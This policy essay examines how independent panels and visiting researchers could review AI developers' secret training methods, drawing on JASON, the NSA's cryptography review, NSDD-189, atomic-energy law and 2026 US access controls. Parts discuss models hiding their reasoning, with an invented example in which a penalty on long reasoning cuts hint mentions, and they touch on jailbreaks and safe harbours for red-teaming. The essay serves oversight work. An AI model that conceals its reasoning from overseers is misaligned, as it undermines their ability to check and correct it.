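The centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, so they could start quickly. They don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the agencies whose judgements they would check. A research centre that annoys the Pentagon could lose much of its income, whereas a JASON member who does so still has a university salary. The proposal also leaves the final decision with the agencies, and it covers what models can do rather than how companies train them.

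*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a future in which the US government takes over the development of the most advanced AI, and draws on nuclear-era precedents to propose expert oversight of the project. The secrets would then belong to the government, as they do in most JASON studies, so the panel would not need any company's permission. But it would be much more exposed to pressure from its sponsor, because the government would both run the project and pay for the panel's criticism of it.

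The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) receives technical feedback from representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, including China. Such a broad international panel is useful for a public summary of the science, but American developers would be very unlikely to show it their training recipes.

### Why an industry board is a poor substitute

Governments have often filled AI advisory boards with the people who run AI companies. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member board on AI safety and security. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* lists the heads of 12 companies among the board's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet. The homeland security secretary said it was very important to have the technology's developers on it.

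His argument was reasonable for that board's task, which was supposed to be helping operators of power grids, railways and other critical services use AI safely. Company chiefs know what their products can do and can order changes to them, and the board wasn't set up to examine its members' secrets. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, still saw a conflict of interest, because companies that keep their models closed could recommend against open ones "for safety reasons" and profit from the advice.

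| | JASON | 2024 Homeland Security board |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The members | The department |
| Who sits on it | Mostly academic scientists | Many company chiefs, with some officials |
| What it works from | Classified briefings and documents | Members' knowledge of their own industry |
| Main product | Technical studies | Recommendations for operators of critical services |
| Main weakness | A sponsor can stop paying or withhold a report | Members can profit from their own advice |

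A board like this would be badly placed to say whether a secret training method makes models hide their reasoning. If OpenAI's method were under review, Anthropic's chief executive would have to either read a rival's secrets or judge the method without seeing them, and OpenAI wouldn't accept either.

Companies can also influence a panel before it exists. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, called for a body to inform governments and the public about AI safety. Two of the seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, ran AI companies at the time. Their expertise was relevant, and the proposal may have been good, but companies shouldn't write the rules on which of their own records a panel may open.

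### Who should pay for an AI panel

Congress should pay the panel's basic costs directly, for several years at a time, and let agencies pay for the studies they want. That way, no agency could close the panel by ceasing to commission studies. The $3 million the House added for JASON's overheads in fiscal 2021 gives a rough idea of the minimum Congress would need to provide.

A panel is also more likely to last if it has several sponsors. Suppose that any sponsor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. A panel with one sponsor has a 0.9^10 ≈ 35% chance of keeping it for ten years. If a panel has three sponsors that decide independently, and can replace any it loses by the next year, the chance that all three leave in the same year is 0.1%, so the panel has a 99% chance of lasting ten years. Real agencies answer to the same president, however, and one order could make them all withdraw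 together, so the basic funding needs to be in law.

The panel should also have money to study questions that nobody in government has asked. JASON's report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam addressed such a question. An agency that hopes to use a powerful model has little reason to commission a study of whether the model's training was safe.

### Whether companies must open their records

When NNSA sponsors a study of plutonium, it can tell its own laboratories to brief JASON. No agency can order an AI developer to share its training records in the same way, and a security clearance gives scientists no right to see a private company's secrets. An AI panel would need either the developer's consent or a new law to see those records.

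A voluntary panel could begin sooner, and engineers might speak more freely to guests than to inspectors. But as with voluntary embedded assessments, a company with something to hide could refuse access or offer very little.

The law should therefore require frontier developers to answer the panel's written questions and provide only the records relevant to them. A regulator could hear objections, much as European regulators do when a platform says a request endangers its trade secrets. Members would read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and report their findings to the sponsor without the technical details needed to reproduce the work. They would also need a legal duty to protect the company's secrets, since the clearance agreement covers only government secrets.

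The power to compel records would let the panel compare developers, which an assessor working inside one company cannot do. Suppose three developers use similar scoring rules in training, but only two of them produce models that hide their reasoning. A panel that could read all three sets of records might find the difference that explains this. None of the companies could find it alone, because none would show its records to the others. The panel would also become a very attractive target for spies, because it would know more of the industry's secrets than any single developer.

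### How many members, and what they may own

A larger panel covers more subjects, but its work is harder to keep secret. For a public UN panel, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups of the same size, for a total of up to 100 places. That is probably too many for secret work. A very small group, however, may lack expertise. Scientists told Zhang (2026), in *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*, that the US Energy Department's smaller new advisory committee may not be equipped to plan the future of the physical sciences.

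A panel of about 40 members seems reasonable. If each gave six weeks a year, the panel could do 240 weeks of work, enough for ten studies that each take six people four weeks. Only the six people working on a study should read its secret material. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a year, as assumed earlier, a secret that all 40 knew would have an 18% chance of leaking within a year, compared with 3% for one that six people knew.

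Finding 40 experts without conflicts of interest would be difficult, because many have worked for a developer, hold its shares or rely on its research credits. Suppose 24 of the 40 have ties to one of four developers, six to each. If members only had to stay out of studies of the developer they had ties to, 34 would be available for a study of any one developer. If a tie to any developer ruled them out of all studies, only 16 would be available.

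The looser rule isn't safe to apply to shareholders. Someone with shares in Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, and might learn one of OpenAI's methods that would be valuable to Anthropic. Members should therefore own no shares in any frontier developer. Former employees know where to look and what a misleading record looks like, so they could study other companies once they had sold their shares, and their old employer after several years. Every team should include some people who have never worked for a developer, and nobody should take a job with one soon after reading a competitor's secrets.

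The panel would lose some good candidates because of these rules. According to Palladium, Britain tried for years to copy JASON and failed because its physicists weren't interested. Many AI researchers can earn far more at a developer than at a university, so they may not be interested either.

Members should choose their successors, as JASON's do, but an ethics officer from outside the panel could reject a candidate over a conflict of interest, though not over the candidate's opinions. This check is needed because the first Jasons were all friends of the founders, and a similar circle of AI researchers would include many former colleagues of AI developers. The panel should also publish its members' names and financial ties. In 2019 only JASON's chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged belonging to it. Anonymity gives members some protection from harassment and foreign spies, but it prevents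 readers from checking for conflicts of interest, which are likely to be much more common in AI than in plutonium science.

### How fast it must report

JASON works too slowly for AI. The group carried out its latest plutonium study in 2025 and finished the summary in March 2026, and the summary was published 135 days later, in August. That delay is acceptable for a study of plutonium, but in the same time an AI developer might have replaced the training method under review.

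Governments are already setting shorter deadlines. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US task force led by the director of national intelligence gave itself 120 days from mid-October to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force is commissioning a report from the President's science advisers on AI risk, covering hacking, biology and the control of models. A standing panel could answer such a request quickly because its members would already be cleared, but only if some were available outside the summer.

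For urgent questions, the panel could send a short letter within 30 days and a full report within 90. In the letter, members should state how confident they are and what evidence would change their minds. JASON's two-page 2019 letter on plutonium called for acting "expeditiously", which helped NNSA justify its production plans for years. The 2026 study, which had more evidence, no longer called for urgency.

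The panel should also write its own public summary, due within 30 days of the full report. In 1989 the Pentagon published a summary saying that JASON had "endorsed the concept" of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for satellites that would ram enemy missiles. Members, including the chairman, told reporters that this overstated their support. They corrected the record but angered the officials who ran the programme, and the group partly depended on those officials' goodwill.

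## Getting findings out and having them checked

JASON's members could correct the Pentagon's account of their views on Brilliant Pebbles because they had written the study. Other readers of a restricted study have no such way to check what they are told. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has compared matched pairs of models, read the scoring rule and found that a penalty on long reasoning makes models leave hints out of what they write. Her readers can't see the rule or the training records.

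The host might suppress a researcher's report. Say a host commissions ten studies and four turn out badly for it. If it blocks three of those four, six of the seven published reports are favourable. That is 86% instead of 60%, even though every published report is accurate.

The host might also let the researcher publish a conclusion without the evidence others would need to check it. METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic came close to this.

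A researcher might also soften her report to keep her access. Suppose she hopes to write four more papers using this host's records and thinks a harsh report would add 25 percentage points to the chance of losing access. On average, she could expect to write one fewer paper if she published it, even if the host never threatened her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes researchers who fear losing their accounts with AI companies, and perhaps later jobs there. Nobody has measured how often such fears change what people write.

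### The cryptography review

The United States once reviewed other people's research, aiming to prevent dangerous publication without suppressing science. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind modern encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded their technique as classified, although they had used no secret material. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' society that presenting such work could break arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed both sides, reports that Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they wouldn't tell him.

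The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration had any appetite for one. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, which recommended a voluntary system instead. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, sets out the procedure:

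1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and decided which topics it wanted to see.
2. An author sent a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
3. The agency returned it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appointed two members and the President's science adviser appointed three.
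5. The author and the journal could ignore the outcome.

George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, voted against the plan. In 1978 the Patent Office had ordered him to keep his encryption device secret. It gave no reason, end date or way to appeal, and withdrew the order only after public protests. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary review might become compulsory.

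By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 voluntarily submitted papers and seen a security problem in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, counts 35 papers by 1982, also with two requests for changes. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500, but the agency no longer gave exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". If the early rate of 2 in 46 had held, that number would be about 22, but outsiders had no way to find out. At least one researcher didn't publish because of an NSA request. Some computer scientists thought that even voluntary submission discouraged research, and a count of flagged papers leaves out work that people decided not to start.

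The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography exploded. Wallerstein's account of why the review had worked makes this plausible. In 1982 the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject, and few papers worried it. Once banks and software companies needed encryption too, the agency could no longer expect to see most of the important work. It had wanted much more than review from the start, but Diffie and Landau (2002) call its attempt to gain legal control over the field "a dramatic failure".

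Some of those conditions would hold for a vetted AI scheme, since it might admit a few dozen people and its host would understand their work. But the cryptographers wrote from their own ideas, so few of their papers contained anything the NSA needed to hide. If a researcher has read a developer's scoring rule, nearly every draft she writes will contain something the developer needs to hide, and she has probably signed an agreement that stops her from ignoring the reviewer. The scheme therefore needs binding limits on how the host reviews her drafts, which the voluntary system could do without.

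A scheme also needs a reviewer who knows the field. In 1986 three Israeli scientists applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They lectured on the work that summer in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep it secret. Colleagues telephoned the NSA, a *New York Times* reporter prepared a story, and the order was lifted within two days. Landau thinks the NSA, whose cryptologists knew the work was public, probably helped to get the order lifted.

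### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In 1982 officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology through universities. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, examined the problem for the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report. It found that universities and open scientific communication had been the source of very little of the loss. The panel recommended no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all of these conditions:

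- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

AI training methods clearly meet the first condition, and many would meet the second. Whether they meet the third depends on the method. The last is hard to meet today because Chinese companies make strong models of their own. Under the panel's rule, a government would struggle to justify limits on most university research into training methods.

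For the few cases that met all four conditions but didn't warrant classification, the panel allowed a short review. The university would send the manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but couldn't order any. The panel also wanted the government to record and tabulate the restrictions it imposed, so that people could see how often it imposed them. The panel doubted that the voluntary cryptography review would suit other fields.

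President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) promised that the products of such research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would normally have to classify the work. A *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole that could let the administration tighten control again. The directive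 does allow restrictions under existing statutes, including export law.

NSDD-189 wouldn't protect the researcher's report, because it covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories and excludes proprietary research such as a developer's training method. But its central idea would work well in a company's agreement. The government has to decide what is secret, mark it and accept responsibility for the decision, and anything it hasn't marked is unrestricted. A developer could likewise mark the restricted passages in its records before the researcher reads them. She could then publish anything else she learned, and the developer couldn't declare more of it secret after reading a draft it disliked.

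### A deadline and a list

Review before publication needs a time limit. The National Science Foundation set one in a December 1980 grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman. He had to hold back any results that might need classifying while officials reviewed them, but he could publish if they hadn't finished within sixty days of receiving the text.

Sixty days was a modest delay in a field where the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, but it is long in AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. Thirty days seems a better limit for most reports. The agreement should treat no reply within that time as consent, since otherwise a busy or reluctant host could hold up a report by not replying.

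The agreement also needs a fixed list of what the host may remove, as with embedded assessments, because a deadline alone doesn't stop the host from deleting half the report on the last day. The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar approach to public test reports. According to a summary by UK AISI, its British counterpart, the institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets about chemical weapons or hacking and methods for getting round safeguards. The institute writes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that stating a test's purpose "helps the audience understand how to interpret and apply the results".

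An invented sentence from the researcher's report shows the difference between removing a listed detail and removing a finding:

| Version | Text | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "The scoring rule deducts 0.02 points per 100 words of reasoning, which cuts mentions of the hint from 60% to 30%." | The cause, the size of the effect and the recipe |
| Listed details removed | "A penalty on long reasoning cuts mentions of the hint from 60% to 30%." | The cause and the size of the effect |
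| Too much removed | "Some training choices may affect how fully models report their reasoning." | Almost nothing |

A competitor could still learn from the middle version that the developer penalises long reasoning. If that fact is the secret, the host could replace the stated cause with "one feature of the scoring rule" but should leave the numbers as they are.

Under its published rules, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, shows developers its reports before publication and lets them point out confidential business information. Developers can't remove results to hide poor performance, and SecureBio tells readers whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

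The two sides will still disagree about some passages. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration that doesn't hold up the whole audit. The cryptography review's appeal committee is a good model for choosing the arbitrators, because the agency that wanted a deletion appointed only a minority of its members.

### A public conclusion and a restricted annex

Some evidence will have to stay secret even under a fair list. The usual answer is to publish the conclusion and put the evidence in an annex for people with permission to read it. For example, the Corson panel published its main findings, and the National Academy kept a classified version of the panel's intelligence work for readers with clearances.

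Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for AI audits. The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes its regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, which is essential if the company writes the summary. The author could also publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code computed from the file. Editing the file would change the code, so if a court or a later government opened the annex, readers could check that it was the original.

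An annex is useful only if someone competent reads it critically, and a board may lack the expertise or a regulator the time. The best reader is a second team with the same access and no stake in the first team's reputation. Brundage and colleagues mention having a second team repeat an audit as a way for an oversight body to inspect auditors' work, and they want full reports to be detailed enough for another auditor to reproduce the key steps.

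In the earlier example, a clean report from a team that finds a serious hidden problem 80% of the time lowered the risk from 20% to about 5%. If a second team with the same detection rate works independently and also finds nothing, the risk falls to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 1%. But if the second team runs the same tests on records that the host selected for the first, it will probably miss the same things, and the risk will stay near 5%.

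Repeating a study also exposes the secret to more people. At the leak rate assumed earlier, going from six readers to twelve raises the yearly risk of a leak from about 3% to 6%. A host could limit the added risk by having the second team repeat only the decisive step. In the researcher's case, two people could retrain one pair of models and rerun the hint test, with the questions and passing score fixed in advance.

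### Saying what was refused, and whom to tell

Visiting researchers need the same right as embedded assessors to describe the limits of their access, and *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template. The template covers the level of access, the time and computing power available, how the evaluators were selected, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also list what they left out and why, including anything the company refused to show them.

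If the host blocks a report about a serious danger, the researcher needs to be able to take the complete text to a regulator without breaking her agreement, even if the public has been told that something is missing. The agreement must name an office that may receive the developer's secrets, and that office needs secure systems and staff who can understand a scoring rule. The office should confirm receipt and tell her by a fixed date whether it will act. The host must not be able to end her access or sue her for using this channel honestly.

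People can misuse this channel, for instance after losing an argument about wording, but the office can reject weak complaints. Because the office also keeps the information secret, a mistaken report does much less damage than a mistaken publication.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

Most people who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, and its terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), summarises a review of seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. The review covered how researchers could get access, what research the companies protected, and whether the companies explained account suspensions and heard appeals. None of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

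Where protection existed, it applied almost entirely to traditional security research, such as breaking into someone else's account, and usually didn't cover testing whether a model would help build a cyberweapon. Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't be sure they were protected until after they had done the work. They have some reason to worry about legal claims. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT for the case amounted to hacking.

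Klyman and colleagues propose two safe harbours, which are promises to protect people who follow set rules. Under the legal one, a company wouldn't sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, it wouldn't suspend or slow down their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

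The main difficulty is that an attacker and a researcher can type the same prompts. Klyman and colleagues propose that credible third parties review exemptions in advance, or at least hear appeals against unfair suspensions. The legal promise would cover only people who could later show they had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so an attacker couldn't rely on it.

The review covered models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and some policies have changed since. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic began paying people who find general ways round its safeguards in areas such as biological weapons. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for reporting security flaws, released a standard promise to protect AI researchers that any developer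 can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a 2022 Justice Department decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main US hacking law. HackerOne sells testing services, so it benefits from more testing, but one standard text is still better than seven different ones. The promise only protects researchers who test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

Safe harbours don't cover the researcher who read the scoring rule, because she risks a legal claim for revealing a secret, so she needs similar protection in her agreement. Brundage and colleagues favour protecting auditors who follow established practice, provided somebody remains liable if a model then causes harm. They warn that auditors have far less money than the companies they assess, and may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued if a critical report hurts the share price.

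### Can closed review replace open criticism?

Every remedy so far relies on selected people to do the checking. Cryptography shows why that is a serious limitation. In the 1970s the US government adopted an encryption standard, DES, for banks and businesses. Nobody had asked Diffie and Hellman to review it, but they argued publicly that its key was too short. Inman said in 1979 that claims of NSA tampering were "totally false". According to Corrigan-Gibbs, declassified documents later showed that the agency had tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48 and had settled for 56. A 56-bit key leaves an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as a 64-bit key.

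A closed panel of cleared experts might also have noticed the short key, but some of its members would have worked for the agency that wanted it. A vetting body in 1975 probably wouldn't have invited Diffie and Hellman either, who were working on commercial computer security, a problem the NSA hadn't yet taken up. Open criticism can come from people whose usefulness nobody can predict, and they don't need the host's permission to keep criticizing.

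The reply is that, unlike the standard Diffie and Hellman read, a developer's training records aren't public, so the realistic alternative to a few informed readers is often no informed readers at all. This is convincing as long as closed review doesn't replace open review. Closed review would do harm if a developer cited a private audit as a reason to restrict outside testing, or if people took "independent experts have checked this" to mean more than it did.

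Closed and open review can also support each other if the public conclusion is specific enough for outsiders to test. They can't test "We found no serious concerns," but anyone with a modest budget can test "Models trained with a penalty on long reasoning mention hints half as often" by adding such a penalty to a small open model. If several groups outside the scheme try this and don't find the effect, the host and the researcher will have to explain the difference.

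### Five measures of surviving scrutiny

A scheme can publish these figures every year without revealing secrets. It needs a public register that lists each study when it begins, because otherwise blocked studies will be missing from the count.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports published | Reports published, divided by studies completed or abandoned | Studies that end with neither a report nor an explanation |
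| Median delay | Days from the author's finished draft to publication | Unfavourable reports take much longer than favourable ones |
| Unwelcome findings released | Published findings that contradict the host's own public claims | None after many studies |
| Independent repeats | Main results that a second team has tested, and how many held up | None, or the host chose both teams |
| Refusals with reasons | Share of refused requests and removed passages that came with a written reason | Reasons that only say "confidential" |

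The delay should be measured separately for favourable and unfavourable findings. If 14 favourable reports each take 30 days and six unfavourable ones each take 150, the overall median is 30 days, which hides the longer delay for unfavourable reports.

A lack of unwelcome findings means little when a scheme has produced only a few studies. Suppose honest work would turn up something unwelcome in one study out of three. A scheme with three studies would have a 30% chance of reporting nothing unwelcome. After ten studies the chance is under 2%, and suppression or self-censorship becomes a much more likely explanation. To tell these two apart, the scheme could ask people who no longer need its access to study the same models. If they report problems much more often than current members do, the members are probably censoring themselves.

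## Whether sharing with governments moves control from companies to states

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a government. But a government that helps check companies could end up deciding who else may check them.

A scheme risks letting more people know a secret while leaving fewer people to decide who may know it. Suppose three developers each choose their own visitors, and each independently has a 40% chance of accepting a particular researcher. She then has a 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% chance of finding at least one host. Now suppose each developer also briefs 20 officials, so 60 more people know something secret, but a government office must approve every outside visitor. If the office approves 70% of qualified researchers, her chance falls to about 55%. If it objects to her in particular, her chance is zero at all three companies.

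*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warned that centralising decisions about access too much could lead to the abuse of regulatory power. This was speculation at the time, but events in the United States have since provided some evidence for it.

### The American events of 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is the basis for the voluntary review of up to 30 days mentioned earlier. The review period comes before even selected "trusted partners" get the model, although press reports often describe it as a wait before public release. Officials also help to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

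The administration gave security reasons. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cyber defence, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. Officials had been worried about hacking since Anthropic warned about its Mythos model in the spring. Giving hospitals and utilities early access follows the same reasoning as Project Glasswing.

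Ten days later the government went much further. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes a letter of 12 June in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The directive covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to separate Americans from foreigners, so it cut off all its customers.

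The letter cited technologies essential to national security, and the two sides disagreed about a possible "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations then circulating. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other was that the administration was escalating its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

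Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry believed the action had "any factual basis". He had read an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, reports that he found no risks in the analysis that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. Officials may have had evidence that Stamos hadn't seen, but outsiders can't tell.

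On 26 June both leading developers announced limited releases, according to an Associated Press report in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 unnamed customers that the administration had approved. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 stayed offline. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". It called the limited release a temporary step, and the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

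By mid-July the government's role seemed to be growing. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that officials now decided which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of a similar programme called Daybreak. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) writes that both partner lists need government approval. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, so the public doesn't know whether a developer could still admit a partner over the government's objection.

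### A list with unpublished rules

Officials finished the framework for carrying out the order around the start of August but didn't publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that neither the public nor much of the industry knew which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some leaked details. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials take part in the review, so no single office runs it. These are sensible ways to protect a model, but they leave unclear how a company becomes a trusted partner.

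The secrecy also favoured large companies. Smaller competitors had to guess at rules that a company with access could plan its releases around. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to it among the things outsiders didn't know.

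The White House accord of late September is more open. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December officials and the six signatories set some dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord therefore leaves most of the checking to the companies and their auditors, while the government keeps some influence over who gets new models first.

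### From models to know-how

All of this concerned access to models, and nobody is known to have ordered a developer to hand over a training method. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. A nearly finished model reveals fairly little about how its developer made it.

That could change without a new order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and warns that collecting these details in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

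Under the deemed-export rule, a letter like Lutnick's could also keep foreign researchers away from a developer's training records. The June directive came close to doing this when it barred some foreign employees from using models that, according to Froman, they had helped create and were maintaining.

A government's control over know-how would also be harder to reverse. Anthropic could switch Mythos 5 off and on again, but it couldn't take back a training recipe once officials had read it. If hundreds of engineers had already learned a recipe, a government that wanted to restrict it would have to restrict the engineers, for instance by limiting where they travel, whom they work for and what they publish.

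Under current American law, the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That leaves out a method that a company developed with its own money, although Congress removed this limit once, for atomic energy.

### The atomic precedent

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's reactors and the material that fuels both reactors and bombs. It also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered almost all information about making weapons, producing their fuel and using that fuel for power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

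The full monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, which required knowing how reactors worked. A few contractors, such as General Electric and Westinghouse, had learned this while working for the government, which gave them a large advantage over other companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, signed on 30 August, let companies own reactors under licence. In 1955 the Commission began to issue access permits, which allowed companies to read Restricted Data about civilian uses.

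An applicant had to show that the information would be useful in its business or profession, and its staff had to pass a background investigation. This investigation was light for less sensitive data and fuller for more secret material. The Commission issued hundreds of these permits.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a reactor | Government, with narrow exceptions | Companies with a licence |
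| Owning reactor fuel | Government only | Government only, until Congress changed the law in 1964 |
| Reading secret reactor know-how | Officials and government contractors | Also cleared staff of permit holders |
| Reading weapon designs | Officials and weapons contractors | No change for permit holders |
| Sharing industrial know-how with other countries | Forbidden until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards | Allowed under formal agreements |

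The permits show that a state can reopen secret know-how to people outside its own programme without publishing it. But doing so took a new statute and a strong commercial reason. The rules were much better suited to an engineering firm that wanted to build a reactor than to a scientist who wanted to check the Commission's safety claims. The Commission could also close a subject again. In 1967 it told private companies to stop their own research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because it feared the knowledge would help other countries make bombs.

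A government monopoly of this kind is less likely for AI. The US government had paid for the wartime atomic project and controlled most of the results when Congress acted, but AI know-how is spread among several companies and at least two countries. To monopolize it, a government would have to take it away from people who already use it every day. A government could far more easily impose a veto over who else may learn it, and the partner list is already close to a veto over who may use a model.

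### Are states more accountable than companies?

Nobody elected a developer's executives, and states have courts, legislatures and inspectors that companies lack. If the story about the South Korean company is true, Anthropic was deciding on its own which foreign businesses could use an unusually powerful hacking tool, and it was reasonable for an elected government to want a say.

Even critics of the administration accept part of this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June directive the worst kind of licensing, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

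Courts and legislatures had very little to do with what happened in 2026. Like most presidential orders, Executive Order 14409 creates no right enforceable in court, so a company left off the partner list couldn't sue under it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the customer-by-customer approvals as "No law. No process. No oversight." Several senators wrote to the administration asking about the framework, and after it was finished in August, the Center for American Progress was still calling for hearings.

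The European Union's AI Act instead gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts to help. The American review relies on a classified threshold, and RUSI considers this contrast "arguably the heart of the matter". The European approach has its own weakness, since developers are reluctant to show much to a regulator that might penalise them. But a developer that thinks the AI Office has exceeded its powers can cite the article that sets them out.

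Courts also tend to defer to governments about secrets. In 1948 a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled for the government without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment.

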